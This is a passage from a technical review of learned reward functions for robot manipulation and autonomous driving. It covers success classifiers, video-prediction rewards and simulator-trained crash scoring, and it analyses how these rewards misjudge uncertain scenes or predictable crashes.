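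Suppose that in the three-state example someone marks the path from lane to kerb to pavement, and α is 0.5. The signal on the pavement's reward changes from −0.007 to about −0.5, so training would soon move away from reward B. But the marked path stays in the dataset, so the signal never fades, however low the reward falls. A separate constraint has to stop the fall, and Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues suggest regularising the network's gradients. The marks establish that the pavement is bad, but its final reward depends partly on that constraint.

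In tests on short routes in five places, a human operator stepped in whenever the robot strayed from normal behaviour, for example by leaving the pavement. Without counterfactuals, the system averaged 7.7 interventions per 100 metres in the two places that appeared in its training data and 7.2 in the three that did not. With counterfactuals, the averages were 2.3 and 1.5. On an unfamiliar 1.9 km route, the full system needed one intervention, while the strongest competing system needed 48 and ran out of time after 1.3 km.

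Comparing the system with and without counterfactuals is more informative than comparing it with the rival, which also had a different perception system. However, the first comparison used only two runs per place, and it doesn't show whether using the same hours of human work for more demonstrations would have helped as much. All the systems had a separate module to avoid collisions, so the figures mostly measure whether the robot respected pavements and crossings. Like the 2016 cost map, the reward uses sensor data from a single moment, which limits it among moving pedestrians.

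### Success classifiers and how policies fool them

For many manipulation tasks, showing the result is easier than showing how to achieve it. A person can photograph a book on a shelf without knowing how to steer a robot arm. A success classifier learns to estimate the probability that the task is done from such photographs and images of unfinished attempts. Researchers typically use the logarithm of this probability as the reward, so an image with a probability of 0.01 receives a reward of −4.6 and one with 0.5 receives −0.7. The classifier can also represent goals that no single image can show, such as a book in any of several empty slots.

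The classifier's weakness is its negative examples. If they all show the arm at rest or moving at random, the classifier has not been trained on near misses, an arm blocking the camera or a book lying in front of the shelf. Some of these images will get high scores by accident, and a policy that tries thousands of positions during training tends to find them. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) used a fixed classifier to train a real arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. The resulting policies failed every trial.

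### The policy's own states as negatives

The policy produces the relevant failures during training, so they don't all have to be photographed in advance, which would be impossible. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh et al., 2018) uses this in a method called VICE, which repeats three steps: run the policy and record the states it reaches, train the classifier to separate the success examples from those states, and update the policy with the new classifier. If the policy reaches an image that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that image becomes a negative example in the next round and its score falls.

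This is close to maximum-entropy IRL, with success images in place of the expert's visits. It also creates a problem: when the policy starts to succeed, its successes count as negatives too. An ordinary classifier could then do no better than 0.5 on a finished task. VICE instead uses a classifier of the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

and takes the reward from f. The term π(a | s) accounts for how likely the policy was to choose the action, so f can settle at the log-probability of success even when D can no longer tell the two sets apart.

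Fu and colleagues tested VICE in simulation against a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from a random policy. In one task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. It ended an average of 2.7 metres from the goal with the fixed classifier and 0.6 metres with VICE. When an arm had to push a cylinder to a target, VICE reduced the average final distance from 0.25 to 0.09. VICE also did better on both tasks than a correct reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere, probably because its score rises as the robot gets closer. But it needed 10,000 examples of success states for the pushing task.

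Singh and colleagues adapted the method to real robots. They let it reuse stored experience, which greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. They also had the robot show a person, at regular intervals, the image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success and ask whether it is one. This worked better than the usual active-learning practice of asking about the most uncertain image, presumably because a policy can exploit only failures that the classifier mistakes for successes.

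| Success rate over 10 trials | Mug on coaster | Cloth over box | Book on shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each task used 80 success images, 25 to 75 questions, and 1.5 to 4 hours of robot time. VICE alone scored zero on the mug task, which suggests that negative examples from the policy are not enough when there are few positive ones.

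### Success classifiers in later robot learning

Later real-robot systems kept this basic design. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combined VICE with a compressed representation of the camera images and a second controller that disturbs the scene so the robot practises from more varied situations. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) used the last few frames of each demonstration as success examples, so they didn't have to be collected separately, and again used the policy's states as negatives.

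A classifier can also be too accurate to provide a useful reward. Early in training, a robot's attempts look nothing like a finished task, so the classifier can reject all of them with near certainty and give a slightly better attempt hardly any more reward than a worse one. *Self-Improving Robots* addresses this by limiting how sharply the classifier's output can change and by training it on randomly cropped images and on blends of successes and failures. An image that mixes 70 per cent of a success with 30 per cent of a failure, for example, gets the label 0.7. Singh and colleagues had used the same kind of blending to make their rewards smoother.

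More recent success classifiers build on large pretrained models and take the task instruction as input, so one model can evaluate many tasks. In their survey, Liang, Lin and colleagues describe SuccessVQA, a vision-language model fine-tuned to classify whether a video shows the task being completed, and RoboFuME, which learns from demonstrations and unsuccessful attempts.

They also point out that a classifier can reject only the kinds of failed outcome that its negative examples cover, unless it has some other way to connect the image to the instruction. If every negative for "open the middle drawer" shows a closed cabinet, the classifier may well accept an open upper drawer. VICE would eventually add such images to its negatives, but only if the policy opened the upper drawer during training. A classifier that is fixed after its own training would keep rewarding the wrong drawer.

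## Video prediction as a reward, and its failure in uncertain scenes

A video prediction model can be trained on recordings of experts alone, whereas a success classifier also needs examples of failure. The model learns to predict the next frames of a video from the earlier ones, and a policy is then rewarded for behaviour to which the model assigns a high probability. This method requires no labels, recorded actions or written goal, and the reward is dense. Three works from 2023 and 2024 developed the method, each with its own measure of predictability.

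### The probability of the next frame

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced VIPER, short for Video Prediction Rewards. When the policy's action leads to frame x_{t+1}, the reward is

r_t = ln p(x_{t+1} | x_{t−k}, …, x_t)

where p is the probability under the video model and k sets how far back the model looks. A frame that the model predicts with certainty earns 0, and less probable frames earn negative scores. An encoder first compresses each frame into a grid of 64 or 256 codes. A transformer then predicts the codes one at a time, much as a language model predicts words, and the sum of their log-probabilities is the score for the frame.

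A policy can maximise this score without behaving like the expert. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. In 1,000 flips, a typical sequence has about 600 heads and a log-probability of 600·ln 0.6 + 400·ln 0.4 ≈ −673. The single most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, at about −511, although it would almost never occur. A policy that maximised probability alone would likewise aim for the most probable sequence of frames, even if the expert almost never produced it.

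The researchers therefore set a different goal, which is to match the whole distribution of expert videos. This adds a second term to what the policy maximises:

E[ln p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)] + H[q(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)]

Here q is the distribution of frames that the policy produces, and H is its entropy, a measure of how varied the frames are. In practice, VIPER replaces the entropy with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. Without this bonus, the policy's behaviour collapsed.

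VIPER successfully trained agents on 28 simulated tasks without any task reward. The agents came close to expert performance on 15 control tasks, and on seven Atari games they approached agents trained on the game's own score. On six robot-arm tasks they did better than an agent trained on the true reward, which arrives only after a long sequence of correct actions. However, the expert videos came from agents trained on the true rewards or from a motion planner with full access to the simulator's state, so the experiments don't show that suitable video is easy to get where no reward exists.

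### The variety of predicted futures

Rewards like VIPER's can drop on expert videos that were not in the training set, even when the behaviour is just as good. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, responded with a stronger video model and a different score. Their model is a diffusion model, which generates a frame by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. The reward is the negative entropy of its predictions:

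r = −H(p(· | z_c)) = E[ln p(z_k | z_c)]

where z_c stands for the last two frames in compressed form and z_k is a next frame that the model generates itself. The frame that the camera records next does not enter the formula. The score depends on whether the last two frames lead to predictions that all look alike. On seven tasks, predictions that followed expert behaviour differed from one another by 0.017 on a measure of visual distance, against 0.060 for predictions that followed random behaviour.

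The policy trains on a sum of three terms:

(1 − α)·r̄ + α·(novelty bonus) + (1 for success)

where r̄ is the reward above, rescaled using the expert videos. Huang and colleagues set α to 0.95 on nine of their ten tasks, so the video model's term has a weight of only 0.05. It still matters, because performance dropped significantly in two difficult tasks when they relied on the novelty bonus instead. Performance also fell sharply without the success signal, though less so when the task was to open a door.

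With all three terms, the method beat the strongest alternative by 38 per cent on seven gripper tasks and by 35 per cent on three tasks with a many-jointed hand. VIPER and the other alternatives received the same success signal. The method also sped up learning on tasks that did not appear in the training videos. The video model has a more modest role here than in VIPER because it guides exploration towards a goal that another signal defines.

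### Disagreement between repeated predictions

Vista, a driving world model, scores an action before the car carries it out. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Vista*, trained it on about 1,740 hours of driving footage, nearly all from YouTube. Given a camera frame c and an action a, such as a planned path, it generates 2.5 seconds of video. To compute a reward, the researchers generate M = 5 predictions for the same frame and action, each from different random noise:

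R(c, a) = exp(−average variance)

The variance measures how much the five predictions disagree about each number in the compressed video, and it is then averaged over all the numbers. If the five predictions for one number are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, the variance is 0.005 and the reward from that number alone would be 0.995. If they are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, the variance is 0.3 and the reward would be 0.74.

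A video model's predictions should vary more when its input is unlike its training data. Human drivers rarely drive recklessly, so a reckless plan should make the predictions vary more. Gao and colleagues tested this on 1,500 scenes from the Waymo dataset, which was not used to train Vista. They shifted the human driver's path by varying amounts, and the average reward fell as the shifts grew. With coarse commands such as "turn left" in place of paths, the average reward was 0.892 for the human driver's command and 0.878 for a random one.

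This is evidence that the reward reflects distance from what the human did, which is only loosely related to safety. A path shifted half a metre towards an empty lane is as far from the original as one shifted half a metre towards a cyclist. Gao and colleagues suggested using the reward to choose actions, but did not train a policy on it.

### Good driving that scores badly

Suppose a car is following an empty road, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the frame the camera records next. Under VIPER's formula, the car receives a reward of ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11. At the next junction, a van ahead may turn left, turn right, continue or stop, with equal probability. Whatever the van does, the model gave the resulting frame a probability of 0.25, so the car receives ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39. Over ten steps of each kind, the rewards total −1.1 on the empty road and −13.9 at the junction, though the car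 drove equally well in both places.

A better video model would not remove this gap, because 0.25 is the correct probability. The other two formulas have the same problem. If the empty road has one alternative future with a probability of 0.1, the negative entropy is −0.33 there and −1.39 at the junction. Vista's five predictions would show the van in different places, which would raise the variance and lower the reward.

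Huang and colleagues saw something similar in their own tests on two door-opening tasks. The reward for expert runs dropped near the end of the task, which they attributed to the difficulty of modelling how the door moves.

This harms a policy only if its actions can reduce the penalty. If every route crosses the junction and nothing the car does makes the van more predictable, the penalty is the same for all policies and doesn't change which one is best. But a car could raise its score without driving better by waiting for the traffic to clear, taking an emptier road, or staying behind a lorry that hides the junction from the camera. Escontrela and colleagues warn that if the environment is random or the demonstrations are noisy, a policy may learn to seek out states in which the video model is least uncertain.

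In theory, the entropy term in VIPER's objective corrects for this. A driver who matches the expert perfectly would get −1.39 + 1.39 = 0 at the junction and −0.33 + 0.33 = 0 on the empty road. In practice, VIPER replaces the entropy term with an exploration bonus, which does not preserve this balance. Escontrela and colleagues used two such bonuses, one of which rewards disagreement among several models that learn to predict the next step. As these models train on more data from the junction, their predictions should converge and the bonus should shrink towards zero, but the penalty of 1.39 remains because the van is no easier to predict.

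The successes of VIPER and Diffusion Reward are compatible with this argument. In most of their robot tasks, little moves except the arm and whatever it touches, so an improbable frame usually means the arm did something an expert would not. In traffic, other people cause many improbable frames.

### Uncertainty about the world, ignorance and danger

Statisticians call randomness in the world *aleatoric* uncertainty and uncertainty due to limited training data *epistemic* uncertainty. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) gives a text-to-video example of aleatoric uncertainty. The prompt "generate a video of a cat doing something" fits many different videos, and more training data will not reveal which one the user had in mind. Similarly, more footage of junctions will not reveal where this particular van is going. But more footage of snow would reduce the epistemic uncertainty of a model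 that was not trained on snowy roads.

*STORI* (2025), a benchmark of random environments, points out that a world model's uncertainty combines true randomness with variation caused by things the model cannot observe. For example, a child behind a parked van may already be running towards the road. A higher camera would show the child, but more footage from the same camera position would not.

For a set of separately trained models, the total variance of a prediction splits into two parts:

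total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' average predictions

The second part reflects a lack of training data, because models trained on enough data should predict the same average. Vista's five predictions come from a single network, so its reward cannot separate the two parts. As a result, the reward penalises ordinary randomness as well as the unfamiliar actions it is meant to detect.

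A scene's unfamiliarity to the video model is also an unreliable sign of bad behaviour. In the expert videos of the Atari game Pong, the opponent's score was always zero. Once the opponent scored a point during training, the screen showed a digit that had never appeared in that position in the expert videos, and the policy tended to become erratic. Escontrela and colleagues found that hiding the scoreboard from the model made policies more stable.

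Danger can occur with or without either kind of uncertainty, as these examples show:

| Situation | Random outcome? | Missing from training footage? | Dangerous? | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the lane on an empty road | No | No | No | High |
| Driving correctly through a busy junction | Yes | No | No | Low |
| Driving correctly on a quiet road in unfamiliar snow | No | Yes | No | Low |
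| Rolling steadily towards a stationary lorry, too late to brake | No | Partly | Yes | Can be high |

The best argument for using likelihood as a reward is that experts avoid danger, so dangerous behaviour should be improbable under a model of expert footage. This is often true, but much that is improbable is harmless. Liang, Lin and colleagues exclude such scores from their survey because the scores measure what is probable or feasible, not whether the robot has completed the task.

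### Crashes that score well

VIPER can also make the opposite error and give high reward to a failure that is easy to predict. Its reward is the probability of each frame given the frames just before it, so a car loses reward mainly when it departs from expert behaviour. Once the car is heading for a stationary lorry, the next frame is easy to predict because it shows the same lorry slightly larger. The frames after the impact are also easy to predict because nothing moves, so the reward stays high.

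Suppose two runs last 40 steps each. In the first, the car swerves and crashes. Five frames have a probability of 0.05 each, and the other 35 show a stationary scene and have a probability of 0.99 each. The return is 5·ln 0.05 + 35·ln 0.99 ≈ −15.3. In the second, the car drives without error but spends 12 steps at the junction, with four equally likely futures, and 28 steps on the empty road, where each frame has a probability of 0.9. The return is 12·ln 0.25 + 28·ln 0.9 ≈ −19.6, which is lower than the return for the crash.

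The numbers are invented, but VIPER did reward standing still on robot-arm tasks. Its video model at first gave a high probability to videos in which nothing moved, and the resulting policies rarely touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues suggest this was partly because the arm starts slowly in the demonstrations, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Using every fourth frame solved the problem in those tasks, but it would not help with a crashed car, which looks the same however far apart the frames are.

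*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) describes a further weakness of world models. A model trained only on expert driving has hardly any examples of what happens after a reckless action, so it may generate a safe future regardless of the plan. In one example, the planned path leads off the road, but the video generated by Vista does not follow it. If all five predictions show the car safely in its lane, the variance is low and the dangerous plan gets a high reward.

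Yang and colleagues also tested how well Vista's reward works for choosing between plans. They used it to pick a plan in each of 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes where one of two planners failed and the other succeeded.

| Method of choosing | PDM score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Always the first planner | 47.7 |
| Always the second planner | 47.2 |
| Vista's reward | 59.2 |
| Average of the two plans | 66.8 |
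| ReSim with its own learned reward | 74.1 |
| Always the better plan | 94.2 |

Choosing at random would score about 47.5, so Vista's reward carries some information about quality. It closes about a quarter of the gap between random and perfect choice, while averaging the two plans, without judging either, closes about 40 per cent. In a separate comparison, Çakar and colleagues found that the rewards from Vista and VIPER were almost the same for clips with and without collisions.

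### Repairs that judge the predicted outcome

ReSim mainly addresses the second error, the predictable crash. Yang, Chitta and colleagues added simulated driving with random steering and speeds to the training footage to give the world model examples of what follows a bad action. A separate network then uses the predicted video to estimate a score based on infractions, so a crash can score badly even if it is predictable. Removing the simulated footage from the world model's training lowered the selection test result from 74.1 to 69.7.

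This also removes the direct penalty for uncertainty, because disagreement between predictions is no longer part of the reward. But ReSim scores only one predicted video per plan, so the reward depends on which future the model happens to generate. If a plan leads to a collision in one of four equally likely futures, a single prediction will miss the collision three times out of four.

### Comparing what happened with a predicted success

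Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, also use a generative model, but compare its prediction with what the robot did. The model learns from successful robot runs and from videos of people handling objects. Given four recent frames and the instruction, it predicts what the scene should look like half a second later if the task is going well. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers z, and the method compares two changes:

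u = z_now − z_before (what happened)

v = z_predicted − z_before (what should have happened)

The reward combines their direction and size:

direction = cos(u, v)

size = exp(−|ln(‖u‖ / ‖v‖)|)

r = direction × size − 0.3·(1 − size)

The direction term is 1 if the two changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The size term is the length of the shorter change divided by that of the longer one.

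For the robot arm that has to open a drawer, the reward is 1 if the scene changes exactly as predicted. If it changes in the right direction but only half as much, the reward is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If the drawer slides the wrong way by the predicted amount, the reward is about −1. If nothing moves, both terms are about 0 and the reward is −0.3, whereas standing still scored well under VIPER.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested Dream2Reward on 400 real-robot runs, 166 of them failures. They measured the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. Dream2Reward reached 0.95, compared with 0.93 for Robometer. The researchers then kept the same trained network but replaced the comparison with a score for how well the network accounts for the observed outcome. The probability dropped to 0.458, slightly worse than chance, which is good evidence that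 the comparison matters more than the generative model behind it.

The 0.95 figure probably overstates how well the reward identifies failure. All the failures came from a trained policy, while 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations. A reward that merely gave higher scores to the way people move the robot would do well on this test.

The policy results do not have this problem. The researchers used each reward to label a fixed set of recordings, trained a value function on the labels and used it to steer the same robot policy. Across four tabletop tasks, the policy succeeded in 69 of 200 attempts with Dream2Reward, compared with 56 with Robometer and 34 without steering. The improvement over the unsteered policy is clear, but the lead over Robometer could be due to chance.

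Dream2Reward handles the predictable failure well, because a smooth movement in the wrong direction scores badly even if any video model could have predicted it. It only partly fixes the problem with uncertain scenes. The reward no longer falls just because many futures are possible, but the method always makes the same single prediction from the same frames and instruction. If the robot can reach around a cup on either side and the model predicts the left, a good movement to the right will score badly.

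Traffic would make this harder. At the junction, the observed change includes the van's movement, so a wrong prediction about the van would lower the car's score even if the car drove correctly. The published tests cover only manipulation, where the robot causes most of the changes in the image.

GenReward (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for similarity to a generated video with a reward for reaching a goal frame. The goal-frame reward should help against predictable failures, since a stalled or crashed robot does not reach the goal. The comparison with a generated video has the same difficulty as in Dream2Reward when a task can be done well in several ways.

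## Driving rewards trained on simulated mistakes

Recordings of good drivers contain few examples of bad driving and its consequences, but a simulator can produce as many as researchers want. In the CARLA simulator, a car can hit a parked lorry without hurting anyone, and the simulator logs the collision. Researchers can let a program drive well and badly, cut the runs into short clips, and label each clip with a score computed from the simulator's records. They then train a network to predict that score from the video alone. If the network also works on real footage, it can score driving where no such records exist.

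Two systems from 2025 take this approach. RELACS, by Çakar and colleagues, scores what a camera recorded, while ReSim, by Yang and colleagues, scores a video in which a world model predicts the outcome of a planned path.

### Forced turns and missing brakes

Çakar and colleagues collected a dataset called COCA (Counterfactual CARLA). In some runs an expert program drives the car. In others the car doesn't brake, or is forced to go left, right or straight ahead regardless of the situation. If there is a queue at a red light, for example, the expert stops, the car that doesn't brake hits the last vehicle, and the car forced to turn right may leave the road. The street looks much the same in all these clips, so the network has to predict the score from the car's behaviour rather than the scenery.

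The labelling rule is CARLA's older, multiplicative infraction penalty, according to *ETA*, a set of talk slides by Güney, Hamdan and colleagues that also covers RELACS. The factors are 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A clip with no infractions gets 1.

RELACS first compresses the video with Cosmos-Tokenizer, a pretrained model from NVIDIA. A transformer then takes the compressed clip and outputs the infraction penalty, the distance covered, a state value and the type of infraction.

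The distance output replaces the percentage of the route completed, which CARLA uses in its driving score, because the video doesn't show how long the route is. Distance also matters because the penalty factor alone would give a parked car a perfect 1, since it commits none of the listed infractions.

The state value estimates how well the rest of the run is likely to go, much like the expected return in reinforcement learning. In an example from the slides, it falls before a crash, while the infraction penalty changes only at the crash, so the state value would be more useful for an alarm.

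The network learns to recognise a crash and also learns how heavily the simulator penalises it. Suppose the reward is distance multiplied by a penalty factor, which is 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. A car that covers 40 metres and hits a vehicle then gets 40 × 0.60 = 24, while one that brakes safely after 20 metres gets 20. Even a network that predicted this reward perfectly would score the crash higher.

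### From CARLA to real crash videos

Çakar and colleagues tested RELACS on unseen COCA clips and on real driving videos from YouTube. They compared its scores with those from Vista, which rewards agreement between repeated predictions, and VIPER, which rewards probable frames.

| Mean score | Vista | VIPER | RELACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, expert driving | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| YouTube, near-crash | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
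| YouTube, crash | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| COCA, true score 0–0.2 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| COCA, true score 0.2–0.4 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| COCA, true score 0.4–0.6 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| COCA, true score 0.6–0.8 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| COCA, true score 0.8–1 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| COCA, true score 1 or more | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.99 |

The three methods use different scales, so VIPER's score of 0.35 for expert driving doesn't mean that it rates expert driving poorly. Two rank correlations measure how consistently each method gives better driving a higher score. Spearman's ρ compares the clips' ranking by the method's score with their ranking by driving quality. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of clips in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Both range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

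| Rank correlation | Vista | VIPER | RELACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCA, ρ | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| COCA, τ | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| YouTube, ρ | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.66 |
| YouTube, τ | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.55 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.62 means that RELACS ordered about 81 per cent of pairs correctly. VIPER's negative correlations on YouTube mean that it tended to score worse driving slightly higher.

The COCA result shows mainly that the network learned its task, since the test clips come from the same simulator and show the same kinds of mistake as the training clips. Even there, it scored the worst driving too high, with a mean of 0.37 for clips whose true score was at most 0.2. The YouTube result is more impressive because the training labels all came from CARLA. The mean of 0.54 for crashes is close to what the simulator would have given, since a single collision lowers a car's score by only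 35 to 50 per cent under the labelling rule.

However, the YouTube labels describe what happened, not who caused it. If someone else hits a careful driver, the test counts a low score for the careful driver as correct. This is fine for detecting crashes, but using such scores as a training reward would penalise the policy for some collisions it could not have avoided.

RELACS also scored an uncertain scene with no crash above a crash, while the likelihood-based rewards, Vista and VIPER, scored the crash higher. Çakar and colleagues show three clips: an expert drive, a crash, and a highly uncertain scene with no crash. Vista gave the uncertain scene 0.77 and the crash 0.84, VIPER gave them 0.22 and 0.36, and RELACS gave them 1.00 and 0.46. One set of clips can't establish how often this happens, but one would expect this result from the training, because a busy junction where nothing goes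 wrong has a label of 1 in CARLA, however hard it is to predict.

On nuScenes, a dataset of ordinary real driving, RELACS had a mean score of 0.92. This is reassuring about false alarms but is weak evidence of anything else, because Vista had a mean of 0.87 despite barely distinguishing crashes from good driving.

In a more useful test, the researchers rendered versions of real NAVSIM scenes in which the car moved more slowly or faster than in the recording. The distance output rose with speed, as it should, from 0.19 for the slower version to 0.29 for the recording and 0.38 for the faster version. Since both altered versions were rendered, flaws in the rendering can't easily explain why one scored below the recording and the other above it. The test of leaving the route is weaker. The state value fell from 0.79 for the real video to 0.61 for a rendered off-route video, but the rendering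 itself might have caused some of the fall. A rendered video of the car staying on its route would have settled this.

Güney and colleagues attribute the transfer to real video partly to the Cosmos tokenizer. They also list remaining problems. Some types of crash are much rarer than others in the training data, and infractions occupy only a small part of each run. A penalty for a whole clip doesn't show which moment caused it, which makes a dense reward difficult to learn.

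### Scoring a predicted future

RELACS needs a video of the driving, so it can't compare plans that the car has not yet carried out. ReSim's world model generates four seconds of video for such a plan from nine recent frames and the planned path. A separate network called Video2Reward then turns the video into one number.

Yang and colleagues used CARLA to train both parts. An expert program drives for one second, then another takes over for four. The second program may turn the wheel, force a lane change, or disable the brakes and accelerate into the car ahead. The researchers varied the steering angles, speeds, weather and time of day across 220 routes and collected 88,000 clips, about half of them hazardous.

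For the world model, they combined these clips with 4 million from web videos and 85,000 from NAVSIM. During training, they sometimes withheld the planned path for a NAVSIM clip, but never for a CARLA clip. The earlier frames in a CARLA clip don't show that the car is about to swerve off the road, so without the path the model might have learned that cars in ordinary traffic often do this.

Video2Reward trained its reward model on 35,000 clips, all from CARLA. DINOv2, a frozen pretrained image model, processes each frame separately. A small network on top combines the results and predicts CARLA's infraction score. This version of the score covers collisions, traffic lights, leaving the road and driving unreasonably slowly, so a car can't get a full score by driving very slowly.

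The frozen image model, DINOv2, is meant to help the reward work on realistic images as well as simulated ones. DINOv2 was trained on a much wider range of images than CARLA provides, so a car about to hit a wall should produce similar features in both settings. This is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than for RELACS, because Yang and colleagues tested the reward on NAVSIM using videos generated by ReSim rather than recordings of real crashes.

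The generated video also has to follow the requested path. Yang and colleagues tested this on 540 Waymo clips, using paths that human drivers had taken. They estimated the car's path from each generated video and measured its distance from the requested one. The average error was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without simulated training footage and 0.86 with it. The estimator had an error of 0.58 even on real video, so ReSim was fairly close to the best measurable result. For reckless paths, they asked 15 people to compare videos, and ReSim received the most votes for both realism and following the path.

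### Choosing between two plans

The more demanding test of ReSim's reward is the choice between two planners in 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes. The PDM scores from that test give a rough estimate of how often each method chose correctly. The two planners scored 47.7 and 47.2 on their own, and always picking the better plan scored 94.2, so the worse plan in each scene must have averaged 47.7 + 47.2 − 94.2 = 0.7. A method that picks the better plan in a fraction p of the scenes should score about

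94.2·p + 0.7·(1 − p)

A score of 74.1 implies that ReSim's reward chose correctly about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for Vista's reward and 50 per cent for random choice. Removing the simulated footage from the world model's training reduced ReSim's accuracy to about 74 per cent. The difference is about 14 scenes out of 300, so chance may account for part of it.

An error rate of one in five is high for choosing between a safe plan and a failed one, but the researchers picked these scenes because the planners disagreed. In most traffic, both plans would be acceptable and a wrong choice would do little harm.

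Yang and colleagues also tested ReSim's reward on 250 pairs of trajectories, where it again beat its rivals, but this test is much less informative. They paired each expert trajectory with one drawn at random from another sample and assumed the random one was worse. On a straight road, a path from a sharp left turn would take the car into a building, which is easy to reject. A path from another straight road might be as good as the expert's, so neither would be the right answer. Neither case tests whether the reward can detect a plausible mistake, such as braking half a second late.

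Better comparisons require several actual outcomes from the same starting point. A simulator can produce them by running the scene again, while real driving gives only one. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) recorded 13 futures at each of 606 decision points in the CARLA simulator. One follows the expert driver, and the other twelve begin with accelerating, braking, steering left or steering right, each at three strengths. Each intervention lasts 2.5 seconds before the expert takes over again. *BranchDrive* replays the whole route each time and checks that the runs match up to the decision point, but doesn't claim that the match is exact.

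*BranchDrive* predicts measurable outcomes, such as the smallest gap to other road users, rather than training a reward model on video, but its results are still a useful warning. Choosing actions by the predicted outcomes gave a normalised regret of 0.150, compared with 0.267 for a fixed preference among actions. Normalised regret measures how far the chosen action falls short of the best of the 13 actions. However, the chosen actions narrowly failed a check requiring that they not reduce the gap to other road users. When Khanzada and colleagues added a safeguard against this, it rejected every intervention.

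Cameras also contributed little. A model that used the car's recent motion, its route and the candidate action had an average prediction error of 0.504. Adding six camera views reduced the error to 0.501, which was not a statistically significant difference. Over a few seconds, much of what happens to a car follows from its speed and steering, so a low average error on such a test is weak evidence that a model has learned to interpret traffic.

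*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) makes an even stricter comparison by running the same CARLA scene three times: with the original driving, with the car's timing changed, and with the changed timing but without the scene's event, such as a car pulling out of a side street. All vehicles follow fixed scripts, so the runs match, but nobody reacts to the changed driving.

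### Mistakes the simulator doesn't make

The labels for RELACS and Video2Reward depend on privileged information, some of which may be outside the camera's view. If the car hits a cyclist beside its rear wheel, the label will be low even though the front camera shows an empty road. Training on such clips teaches the network to guess. The learned reward doesn't need privileged information when it is used, but someone still has to build a simulator that can supply it for training.

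The mistakes are also limited to those made by the programs that drive badly in the simulator. ReSim's bad-driving program switches from good driving to one of a few reckless routines at a set moment. People more often crash because they misjudge a gap, look away or expect someone else to stop. A reward model may still recognise the resulting collision, because collisions look similar whatever caused them, but it is less clear that the model would detect the error beforehand.

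*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) replaces the simulated mistakes with real ones. The researchers trained a world model on 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 ordinary clips from a collection of dashcam accident videos, plus routine driving from nuScenes. They then tested it and Vista on 100 other accidents, starting half a second before impact and giving each model the path the car had taken. The new model predicted a collision in 86 per cent of the scenes and Vista in 9 per cent. Vista's videos often showed the car leaving the given path, or the gap to the other vehicle never closing.

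Training on thousands of crashes might make the model predict crashes where there are none. On collision-free clips from the same dashcam collection, it did so 8 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Vista. On nuScenes, the rate was at most 1 per cent for both. Each extra false alarm could lead a planner to choose a worse plan over a safe one, but the increase is small compared with the gain in detecting crashes.

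To choose between plans, the researchers applied a hand-written formula, similar in form to the PDM score, to the predicted video. They compared their world model with Vista on 200 NAVSIM scenes where only one of two planners succeeded. Selection scored 0.783 with the new model and 0.637 with Vista, out of a possible 0.959. The formula was the same for both, so the improvement must come from better predictions.

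ReSim's lead over Vista is harder to interpret because ReSim changed both the world model and the reward. Khanzada and colleagues note that errors in systems like this can come from the generated video, the reward or the comparison of actions. No one has yet tested Video2Reward and a hand-written formula on the same predicted videos, so it is still unclear how much the learned reward contributes.

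The crash-trained model also worked on a real van in Wisconsin without further training. A safety operator drove towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, and the model had to choose between continuing and braking. In six trials with five decisions each, it chose to brake every time once the dummy had started to cross, while Vista did so 30 per cent of the time. Before the crossing, it braked unnecessarily in 3 of 30 decisions and Vista in none. The trials covered only one type of hazard at low speed, but the model's errors were on the safe side.

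Each real accident video shows only one outcome, whereas COCA can show what would have happened if the driver had braked. *RISE* (2026) aims for both realism and alternative outcomes by starting from real frames in NAVSIM and nuScenes. A video generator turns a frame and a description of an incident into ten seconds of footage, and another program then estimates the car's path. The streets look real, but the video generator also produces the crash itself, and no physics simulator checks it.

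### From scoring to training

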